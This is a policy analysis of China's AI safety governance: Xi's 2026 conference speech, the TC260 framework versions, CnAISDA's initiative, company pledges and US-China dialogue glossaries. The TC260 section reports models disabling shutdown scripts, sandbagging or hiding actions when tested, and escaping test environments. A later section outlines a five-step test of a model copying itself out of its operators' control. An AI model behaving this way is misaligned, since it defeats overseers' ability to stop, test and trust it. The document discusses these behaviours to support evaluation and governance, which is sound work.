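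Graylin and colleagues heard mixed views at the conference. A leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". But contacts close to Chinese regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and AI companies gave little priority to loss of control. The companies had hardly had time to react to Xi's speech, which he gave that same week, so these conversations are better evidence of the situation before the speech than of its effects.

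Xi did not say which governments would build the warning and response systems, or whether the systems would be national or shared. He followed the safety passage with a call to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an apparent reference to American technology restrictions. China may therefore raise export controls with governments that want to work with it on emergency response.

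The conference chair's statement goes into more detail. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and participants do not sign it, so it shows the Chinese position better than it shows agreement among the 100 or more countries and organisations present. Its seventh point, in the text that Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) carries, is nearly the same as Xi's safety passage, with tiered management added. The next three are more specific:

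- **Frontier models.** They may threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Leading AI companies should develop them with prudence, equip them with guardrails and deploy them safely.
- **AI agents.** These are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. They need clear limits on what they may decide, records that allow people to trace their actions, and alerts when something goes wrong.
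- **Terrorists and criminals.** Countries should fight their use of AI together and set up crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale".

The last of these is the most international safety request in any of the July 2026 texts, but it covers only deliberate abuse. A crisis that began when an AI agent escaped its operators' control would fall outside its wording, even if the same emergency contacts could handle both. The statement also supports mutual recognition of standards, which is a smaller step than recognising test results, because two countries can accept the same standard while each still insists on doing its own tests.

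### Which aid would help with safety

All the pledges with firm numbers in Xi's speech were about aid. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. It will also open AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI-powered weather warning system.

MAZU may well save lives by protecting people from storms, but it does not make AI itself safer. Other kinds of aid are harder to classify, because a company launching a product and an official testing it can use the same computer or training course.

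| Kind of aid | Where it appears | Likely effect on safety capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of other countries' safety tests | 2025 plan, point 12 | Direct, if the recipient can check the results |
| Cyber threat information and joint emergency response | 2026 plan, area 7 | Direct against attackers; less so for a malfunctioning model |
| Safety guidelines for open source | 2026 plan, area 3 | Direct, if they include tests to run before release |
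| 5,000 training places | Xi's speech | Depends on the courses |
| Certificates for AI skills | 2026 plan, area 5 | Could cover evaluators, but names no occupations |
| Computing power | 2026 plan, area 2 | Mainly spreads use; testers need some too |
| Shared data in many languages | 2026 plan, area 1 | Mainly spreads use; could supply material for tests |
| Application centres | Xi's speech | Mainly spreads use |

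If the health ministry of Laos, one of WAICO's founders, wanted a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Lao, Chinese aid could supply an open-weight model, Lao texts to adapt it with and computers to run it on. The ministry could build the chatbot with this aid but would still need to find out whether it is safe.

To find that out, the ministry would need people to write medical questions in Lao, including some in which patients describe their symptoms badly, and doctors to judge the answers. It would have to repeat the tests after adapting the model, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Lao. Aid can pay for the testers, but the ministry would also need an official with the power to delay the launch, which only the Lao government can grant.

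The testing team could be small. If China divided its 5,000 places evenly among 100 countries, each would get 50 over the five years, and ten of those would be enough to start a team. The content of the courses matters more than the number of places. If Chinese regulators mostly understand safety as control of information, their courses might concentrate on finding forbidden content. Some of that skill would carry over to other kinds of testing, since evaluators build a bank of questions and score the answers in much the same way whether the subject is politics or medicine. Testing whether an AI agent exceeds its permissions or hides what it has done takes different methods, which trainees would have to learn separately.

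If the model, the computers and the evaluators' training all come from China, Lao testers may not be independent enough to catch faults that the Chinese developers missed. A country that relied entirely on American companies would face the same risk. Laos could send some trainees to Singapore, or to one of the centres in the UN's network once that is running, and compare what they learn.

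## The national safety framework and the push for shared standards

Suppose Laos trained some of its testers in China and others in Singapore. Both groups then put the same 100 dangerous questions to the Lao health ministry's chatbot. It refuses 80, answers five in full and gives vague, partial answers to the other 15. One group counts only full answers as failures and reports a failure rate of 5%. The other counts partial answers too and reports 20%.

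A technical standard, a published set of agreed rules, can prevent this kind of confusion. For AI safety, it would define terms, such as what counts as a failure, and set the test method. It would also specify the records testers must keep, such as the exact version of the model and its full answers, so that others can check the work.

Test methods matter as much as terms, as shown by two Chinese studies from late 2025 that Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China covered. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions had seven leading models attack simulated networks. None got past realistic defences, and the researchers concluded that the models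 were not yet a significant threat. Models have since become much better at hacking, but results from different tests are still hard to compare. Writing malicious code and breaking into a defended network are different tasks, so a government that read only the headline results could not tell which models were more dangerous.

Standards can also cover how to handle incidents. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee released guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to AI Safety in China. If two countries used the same grades, an official in one would know how seriously to take an alert from the other.

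### TC260 and its yearly framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is part of China's national standards system and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Every September since 2024, TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework. The CAC guided work on the latest version, and one of the CAC's technical centres helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

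The framework is mostly a catalogue of risks with recommended measures, and it isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. China's formal standards have been narrower. AI Safety in China reported that the first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, concentrated on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. Chinese officials and experts therefore take the dangers listed in the framework seriously, but companies do not necessarily have to test for them.

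### How loss of control moved up the list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. To address ethical risks, TC260 proposed filtering data and checking outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls, but these measures would do little about a model that had copied itself to a server abroad.

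Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version classified risks more finely and, for the first time, included principles for grading them. Wen said it also added principles for trustworthy AI and put more emphasis on secondary risks, such as effects on employment.

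The larger change came on 14 September 2026 with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). "Preventing loss of control" is now in the title of one of its five guiding principles. The 2024 version called for timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the new one adds threats to human survival. TC260 writes in the preface that AI shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to improve themselves. The committee asks whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what the official English, as quoted by MIRI, calls "human anticipation and control".

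TC260 also now treats disobedience as a fault that models may already have. Under the heading of inherent risks, next to familiar problems like made-up answers, it warns that a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse instructions. A box describes cases from industry reports, without naming the companies:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
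- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of their test environment to get a better score and intruded into real outside systems.

This matters for standards because testers can measure such behaviour. They can't readily measure whether a model will one day seek power, but they can run 200 shutdown trials and count how often it disables the script, and a laboratory in another country can repeat the trials. The main difficulty, which the box also describes, is that a good score could come from a safe model or from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A useful standard would have to check for this, perhaps by comparing the model's behaviour in obvious and disguised tests.

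Version 3.0 does not represent a settled government view. In May 2026, a guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese officials had raised AI safety for discussion but were still undecided about it. Only six months before, CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The two bodies don't flatly contradict each other, since CAICT was considering future AI with general, human-like abilities, while TC260's box is about existing models. But regulators who have read the box will find it harder to postpone the whole subject.

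### Biological misuse

The framework has covered biological weapons since version 1.0, in which TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee proposed keeping sensitive data from these fields out of training and tracing how customers use AI systems. It treated the three types of weapon together and proposed no separate measures for biological ones.

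Version 2.0 covered catastrophic risks in more depth, including the loss of control over dangerous knowledge and capabilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its remedy was to assess more closely how security flaws spread from open-source and foundation models to products built on them. Carnegie called this unsatisfying, with good reason. Better checks for inherited flaws will not stop a criminal who deliberately strips the safeguards from a model.

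Other parts of the Chinese state have been more selective. In November 2025, the central government published a white paper on arms control that highlighted the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses. Its sections on biological and nuclear weapons did not mention AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China suggested that the government may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, the newsletter was reporting in its headline that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of AI in biology (AI Safety in China, 2026).

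A common standard would be harder to write for biology than for shutdown trials because the biology test questions, like a list of hacking tasks, could help an attacker. Two governments could perhaps agree on how to choose experts and score answers while each kept its own questions secret. The results would be less exact but on the same scale.

### What TC260 wants from other countries

TC260 released version 1.0 partly to promote "consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments, companies and researchers worldwide. In clause 5.10, on international cooperation, it supports an institution for AI governance within the United Nations framework and more cooperation through APEC (a group of Pacific Rim economies), the G20 and BRICS. It also favours closer work with developing countries and with partners in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. TC260 also wanted to study creating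 an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries a stronger voice.

The same clause encourages companies and institutions to share best practice and "jointly develop international standards of AI safety". This joint work consists of writing rules rather than doing research. A separate clause of Version 1.0 calls for research on why AI systems reach their decisions, but it mentions no foreign partners.

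Principle 1.4 covers cooperation in both versions of the framework. The 2024 version called for sharing best practice worldwide, building open platforms and seeking broad consensus through dialogue. The 2026 version calls for making full use of "authoritative, open" platforms such as WAICO, and for better alignment of countries' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. WAICO's founding agreement covers the same three subjects. The Chinese verb translated here as "alignment" (对接协调) means roughly to connect and coordinate, so countries could keep their own rules as long as the rules were compatible.

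The principle also mentions deeper exchange across disciplines and borders, which could include scientists comparing results, but it does not propose joint research projects. Elsewhere in version 3.0, TC260 wants to study "consensus guidelines" for catastrophic risks, which is a little closer to shared research, though the product would again be a set of rules.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted after version 2.0 that the CAC would limit itself to domestic regulation and let the new organisation represent China abroad. The reference to WAICO fits that prediction. The choice is awkward for anyone hoping for tests that both China and the United States accept, because the United States belongs to APEC and the G20 but has not joined WAICO.

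Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. In the same piece, another official described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Foreign governments would probably care most about the outside verification, because a company's own score is weak evidence, especially abroad.

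### Agents that cross borders

In July 2026 the CAC published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Johanna Costigan pointed out in the DigiChina forum with Arcesati that one section is about "respecting diverse governance models". She saw it as part of an appeal to countries outside the West, alongside Xi's promise that AI should not erode other nations' cultures. The heading suggests that the aim is compatible rules, because if every government is entitled to its own model of governance, others can at most ask that the models work together.

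Shared technical standards for agents may be useful even where national laws differ. A traveller in Chengdu might use a Chinese agent to book a room at a hotel in São Paulo, where an American agent takes reservations. Each agent must be able to establish whom the other represents and how much it may spend, and both sides need a record in case the booking goes wrong. China and Brazil could agree on all of this while keeping different laws on what an agent may say about politics. At the conference in Shanghai, Samm Sacks of New America heard people ask whether agents from different countries will be able to interoperate, and under which technical standards.

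TC260 has done some of the groundwork. Its 90-page report identifies 11 security threats to agents and sets out measures against each, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. Version 3.0 of the framework has an appendix on managing agent risks, and its main text covers stolen credentials and excessive permissions, both of which the two booking agents would have to guard against.

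Respect for diversity has limits, however. Costigan doubts, for example, that Beijing would support Taiwan's effort to build its own language model and depend less on Chinese data. A government could also cite its "governance model" to refuse an inconvenient safety test. An agreement on agents would need to specify which rules countries may vary.

### The World Internet Conference report

The most ambitious of these proposals came in a report on global AI safety, which the CAC-organised World Internet Conference released at its summit in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025 (China Daily, 2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and about 40 experts contributed. All 14 members of the writing group, including Zeng and Wang, worked for organisations based in China.

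They want a framework centred on the United Nations, with "widely accepted" rules and standards as soon as possible. They object that only a small group of countries now takes part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models. According to AI Safety in China, their proposals include joint limits on using AI in sensitive fields related to weapons of mass destruction, and a cross-border early warning system built on shared evaluation tools and testing platforms. Countries would also agree on emergency procedures for suspending a risky experiment or stopping a model's deployment.

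A shared evaluation tool is the closest any of the texts comes to joint research. Someone has to design the tool, test it on different models and find out where it fails, and scientists from several countries could do that together. The emergency procedures depend on the tool. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a model had crossed a danger level, Brazil would want to know that its own testers would get the same result before ordering a company to shut the model down.

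The committee can't commit the Chinese government to any of this. Its link to the CAC gives the ideas a route to the regulator, but the official accounts of the summit's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Ten months later, the CAC's own standards committee called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in version 3.0. Xi had used almost the same words in July, so he is a likelier source than the Wuzhen report.

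### Who gains from writing the standards

Critics have reason to suspect that standards work serves Chinese industry. A company whose products already meet a new standard avoids the cost of changing them, which gives it an advantage over competitors whose products don't. Kendra Schaefer argued in the DigiChina forum that WAICO gives Beijing a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI technology. If so, aligning standards through WAICO could help keep those countries using it.

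The framework contains some evidence for this view. Both version 1.0 and version 3.0 list foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety, on the grounds that they can cut off supplies of chips and software. That is a real problem for Chinese companies, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Version 3.0 also criticises closed models, the main products of the leading American companies, because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards and users can't adjust them. But it is just as critical of the weak safeguards on open models, many of which are Chinese.

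Comparable tests need a common method no matter who leads the work, as the two failure rates for the Lao chatbot show. CAICT's comparison of Chinese and foreign safety tests suggests that a common method is possible. It found that the tests use similar approaches but cover different subjects. Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent. Countries could agree on how to run and score a test without agreeing on every topic it should cover. A shared method would be a practical subject for the dialogue between standards bodies that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for in point 8 of the 2025 plan.

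This reply works better for some standards than for others. A rule that testers must report how many attempts a model had gives no company much of an advantage, and anyone can check whether a laboratory followed it. But when a standard sets how agents identify themselves and exchange payments, whoever built the chosen system may gain customers for years, even if a rival system would have been just as safe. Governments that distrust Beijing's motives could therefore join the work on test methods early and bargain harder over the standards for agents.

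## The six-point initiative of the China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented a six-point initiative on international cooperation at its launch in Paris on 11 February 2025. Countries that want to agree on a test method need a body in each country to negotiate it. CnAISDA would fill that role for China, as the national AI safety institutes would for Britain and Japan.

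### Eight members and no staff

The members of CnAISDA are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two bodies under the industry ministry. One is CAICT, the think tank that tests coding models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little on AI, and Singer and colleagues found it the most surprising choice. They suggest it may provide administrative help or represent industry alongside members who worry more about safety.

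CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by Singer and his co-authors. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, called it a "loose network without a secretariat or executive body".

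Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, defended this design in Paris when someone asked why China had no AI safety institute. She replied that many Chinese departments, institutions and companies already worked on the subject, and that a network would let all of them take part (Tsinghua CISS, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). Singer and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that a coalition spares the government from choosing among rival institutions. Both explanations may be true, but either way it is unclear who is in charge. If the British institute found that a Chinese model was helping hackers, it could call CnAISDA, but it would reach a university, where someone would have to persuade a company or a ministry to act.

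The organisers claimed government support from the start. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI counted this as the first public confirmation by an official. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backs the association mainly to have a part in international discussions.

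A year later the association was more active, but its form had changed little. More than 70 people attended its closed-door meeting in July 2026, including visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, to discuss test methods and the mutual recognition of standards. The Institute for AI International Governance listed the same eight members, still described the association as representing China, and promised that CnAISDA would continue to advance research on testing frontier AI. However, the technical work presented came from the association's members. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, presented a Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety.

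### Which word comes first

The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. Even the organisers have mixed up the order in English. Their report on the launch, Tsinghua AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), has development first in the headline and safety first in the last paragraph.

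The Chinese name puts development before safety, which is the usual order in official language. Shanghai's party secretary used it in July 2025, when he described the city as "coordinating development with safety". DigiChina points out that balancing the two is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so a Chinese institution with both in its title is unremarkable. The English name puts safety first, probably in part because the body wants to meet foreign AI safety institutes. The word "association" is more misleading than the change in order, because it suggests an organisation with officers and members' dues.

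### A place among the institutes

MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) describes the initiative as an effort to strengthen cooperation on AI safety and "inclusive development". In the initiative, CnAISDA calls for "an inclusive global AI safety governance framework" that combines work at the United Nations with coordination among AI safety institutes.

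The second half of that proposal is unusual because China's Foreign Ministry treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a sign that Beijing will also discuss frontier risks elsewhere. At the launch, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada gave a good reason for doing so. He argued that managing extreme risks, such as loss of control, depends on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology, whereas each government can mostly handle deepfakes and misinformation at home.

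But China was still outside the international network of institutes, so CnAISDA was partly asking to join. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation saw the network as effectively setting common rules for model testing within the West, and some Chinese experts feared that China would respond by building a rival system. A developer in Seoul or Nairobi would then have to do twice the testing, with no easy way to compare the results.

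### Stopping dangerous models

The initiative's most forceful request, in point 1, is to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. To stop a model from spreading, its developer has to protect the trained parameters from theft and not publish them. Stopping it from operating requires access to the computers it runs on.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes an open-weight model, and a month later testers in London find that it gives useful help with making a pathogen. The company can take down its download page, but thousands of people may already have copies. Governments could ask cloud companies to refuse to run the model. That might work for a very large model, which needs expensive machines, but a small one can run in an office, and a modified copy under a new name would be hard to recognise. The clause would therefore be most useful before release, when only the company has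 a copy.

It also depends on who decides that a model is dangerous. If one government could apply the label by itself, that government might use it against a foreign competitor or against a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics. China has reason to want a narrow definition of "dangerous" because it objects to American technology controls.

CnAISDA calls for cooperation to prevent terrorist organisations from misusing AI, which may be the easiest place to start. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Andrew Yao, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called on countries to work together against the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill might within a year acquire some methods of attack that only states had before, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026).

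### Red lines and early warnings

Point 3 calls for a scientific consensus on red lines that AI systems must not cross, and for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks ...". This is strong language for a Chinese body with official backing. The most specific danger named in the government's Action Plan, five months later, was misuse.

A warning threshold can show that a model is getting close to a red line. For example, a red line might be that a model must never copy itself to a computer outside its operators' control and keep running there. Testers could break this into five steps: finding its own parameters, getting into another computer, copying the parameters across, starting the copy and keeping it running. The warning threshold might be completing any three steps without help. A model that reached it would still be unable to escape, but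 its developer would know to tighten security before training a more capable one. Shanghai AI Laboratory has since published its own thresholds for several such dangers.

Scientists can establish whether a model completed the third step, whether the test environment was realistic, and which step is holding current models back. They can't settle how much risk a society should accept or whether a company must stop training at the threshold. A consensus among scientists would give regulators something to enforce, but enforcement would still be up to the regulators.

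The people behind CnAISDA have made some progress on the consensus. In July 2025 Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the association's launch, signed the "Shanghai Consensus" with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign experts. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that included the London meeting. Concordia reports that the signatories called for global red lines on AI behaviour that others can verify, and warned that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls.

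That is good evidence that well-connected Chinese experts take the danger seriously, since Fu Ying and her colleagues signed it publicly, but it is weaker evidence about Chinese policy. The signatories also agreed that there should be verifiable red lines, which is much easier than agreeing on how to verify them. An outside inspector would need access to companies' unreleased models, and neither Chinese nor American companies would readily give that access to the other side.

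### Shared research and shared tools

In point 5, CnAISDA proposes research networks, expert panels and the exchange of technical tools. This is closer to joint research than anything in the Action Plan's point on safety.

Some exchange of tools is already happening without an agreement. According to AI Frontiers, Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, software developed by the British institute, to test models for frontier risks in 2025. Using the same software removes one source of disagreement and lets a British researcher read the Chinese set-up without learning a new system. It does not guarantee comparable results, because the laboratories may still choose different questions.

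Expert panels are the least novel part, since the *International AI Safety Report* already has one that includes a Chinese nominee. That report avoids making recommendations, so a new panel would be most useful if it made them, for example on where to set the warning thresholds in point 3.

Research networks face a legal obstacle. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's eight members, on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers points out that the boundaries are unclear for AI and that the listing is bound to discourage people. An American researcher could probably discuss a published paper with a colleague at BAAI, but would be wise to ask a lawyer before sending unpublished test code. Many would choose another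 project instead.

A network could start with programs that record and score a model's answers, since these are of little use to an attacker. Programs that automatically search for ways around a model's safeguards help criminals as well as testers, so the network could leave them until its members had agreed on who might use them.

### Testing platforms for developing countries

Point 6 would give developing countries testing platforms. This proposal is more directly about safety than most Chinese aid. The planning agency's cooperation plan of July 2026, for instance, leaves out testing. Unlike the agency, CnAISDA has no money, so its members would have to pay for a platform or find a sponsor.

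How much a platform helps its users would depend on its design. Suppose Kenya wants to test a chatbot for farmers. If Kenyan officials can upload their own questions in Swahili, read every answer and change the scoring, they will learn to test the next system themselves. If they just submit a model's name and get back a passing grade, they will learn only how evaluators in China rated it. Kenya is also a founding member of the international network of institutes, so it could run the same questions through that network and compare the results.

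The operator of a platform would also learn which models a government is considering and what weaknesses it has found in them. A country might not want to give that information to a foreign institution, whether Chinese or American. It could avoid this by running the software on its own computers, if it had enough of them.

At the launch, Andrew Yao suggested helping more cheaply by sending students and scholars from developing countries to study in more technologically advanced ones. This would take longer than opening a platform, but trained people can judge several platforms and notice when one is wrong.

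### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

The day before CnAISDA's launch, Fu Ying and Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on the same panel at another event in Paris. Fu Ying thanked Bengio for his report but called it "very, very long" and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*. The two then disagreed about open-source AI.

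Fu Ying argued that openness makes a model safer because more people can examine it, so they find its weaknesses sooner and developers can fix them. Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* reported this argument in connection with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model had startled the industry the month before. Fu Ying (2025) added in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that the opacity of some large companies' models worried her more. Bengio was concerned that bad actors could misuse open models but, by Fu Ying's account, also acknowledged that openness made it easier to identify potential problems.

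The account of that concession comes from Fu Ying and her own centre at Tsinghua, but the concession is modest and quite believable. It leaves most of the disagreement in place, because finding a flaw and fixing it are separate problems. Users of ordinary open-source software usually want the repair. A bank that learns of a security flaw in its web server will patch it, since the bank would be the victim of an attack. But somebody who uses an AI model to write malicious code has no reason to install a version that refuses, and nobody can make them.

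The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can correct it for every customer in an afternoon, but outsiders can test it only through the company's service and have to trust the company about the rest. Fu Ying is right that this lack of access is a serious fault. It is a reason to give independent testers access to closed models, but it does little to show that publishing a dangerous one would be safe.

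Her position is also in tension with the clause in point 1 on stopping the spread of dangerous models. The two are compatible only if developers test models thoroughly before publishing them and withhold any that fail. Of these two steps, Chinese companies, which Fu Ying says mostly favour open source, have promised the testing.

### The company commitments

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a revision of the voluntary pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. CAICT's notice, which the website Secrss reposted, contains the full text in Chinese and English.

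| Commitment | What companies promise |
|---|---|
| 1. Organisation | Name a person responsible for safety, set risk "baselines" and take suitable precautions with open-source releases |
| 2. Testing | Have experts attack a model before its release or update, to find its weaknesses |
| 3. Data | Detect tampering with training data; protect business secrets and users' privacy |
| 4. Infrastructure | Test the security of hardware and software and prepare for incidents |
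| 5. Transparency | Disclose a model's abilities, limits and possible risks |
| 6. Frontier risks | Do safety research and assess possible misuse in high-risk settings |
| 7. International cooperation | Join global dialogues and exchange experience of finding, assessing and reducing risks; support public education and training |

The seventh commitment is new. It does not mention sharing test results, reporting incidents abroad or letting foreign testers examine a model, so a company could satisfy it by sending an engineer to give a talk at a conference. The sixth now includes preventing frontier risks as well as researching them, but Concordia noted that the revision dropped the earlier references to AI agents and AI in robots and does not define "frontier" risks.

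The English text uses slightly more international language than the Chinese. In Chinese, self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), which becomes "the trust of the international community" in English. The Chinese also refers to bridging the "intelligence divide", to which the English adds "global". The promises are much the same, so a foreign reader loses little by relying on the translation.

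Neither version requires a company to hold back a model that fails its tests. Companies set their own baselines, which should be "realistic" under the framework. In Paris, CnAISDA had called for warning thresholds, but the company promises it issued five months later include none.

#### Who signed

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories of the 2024 pledge, and DeepSeek signed it too. By Concordia's count, five more companies had joined by the summer of 2025, which would bring the total to 22. The five are the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, none of which is best known for building frontier models.

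AI Frontiers, however, reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The two accounts may differ because of how participants were counted. Concordia added the newcomers to the original 17, but this does not show that all 17 had endorsed the revised text. CAICT's notice names the institutions that presented the framework but lists no companies. Therefore, neither DeepSeek's reported absence nor its inclusion in the total of 22 is good evidence of whether it had abandoned its earlier promises or accepted the new ones.

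#### Whether they kept their promises

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of what companies were doing, and that summer it put brief summaries of 43 common practices online. Concordia found the summaries rather generic, with little detail about any single company. An outsider could learn from them that Chinese developers test their models before release, but probably not which tests a particular model failed.

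Compliance with a similar international pledge has been discouraging. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment found very similar to the Chinese ones. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, and two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined shortly before the Paris summit. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. A table published the next month by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, supports the latter finding, showing that some signatories had published a safety framework without making clear how far they had implemented it.

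CAICT said that it would follow up the Chinese framework with disclosure and with "testing and verification". Verification would be the real improvement, but CAICT is not an ideal judge because it has an interest in reporting that the promises are working. It led the drafting of the framework and runs the secretariat of the industry alliance behind the original pledge. It could ask a foreign safety institute to repeat a few of the tests, which would also put the seventh commitment into practice.

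## Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the agenda for US–China talks

Scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) often write for the United States alone, whereas Chinese ministries address their proposals to every government and the China AI Safety and Development Association addresses other countries' safety institutes. This narrower audience changes what the CISS scholars ask for. One of Xiao's first suggestions in her September 2026 article is that China and the United States identify kinds of infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks. She doesn't propose training places or shared computing power, and she gives the United Nations no role.

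Kenya and Laos would gain little from such an agreement, since neither has much reason to expect an attack from the other. Two rivals can start with what each fears from the other, but a plan for all states has to concentrate on what most of them want, largely access to technology.

### Fourteen rounds and two glossaries

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began its Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in October 2019 and had counted 14 rounds by June 2026. The two teams meet in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Brookings (2025) said at a public event that the teams met online during the pandemic and kept mostly the same experts through a change of American president.

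Early in the dialogue, the participants found that without shared definitions they could not understand each other's positions precisely. They decided to write parallel glossaries, in which each team gives its own definitions for readers to compare. The American team published its first version in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risks, but each then defined only nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

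The first entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is "weapons", which the Chinese team defines as instruments and devices for attack or defence that directly kill enemy forces, destroy enemy facilities or defend against attacks. This definition clearly covers missiles, but it may not cover an AI program that switches off a power station without damaging it. An American who would call that program a weapon can learn from the entry that a Chinese colleague might disagree.

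Parallel definitions mean neither team has to give way, but the disagreement remains. Officials who want to sign an agreement eventually have to choose its wording.

### What counts as "super intelligence"

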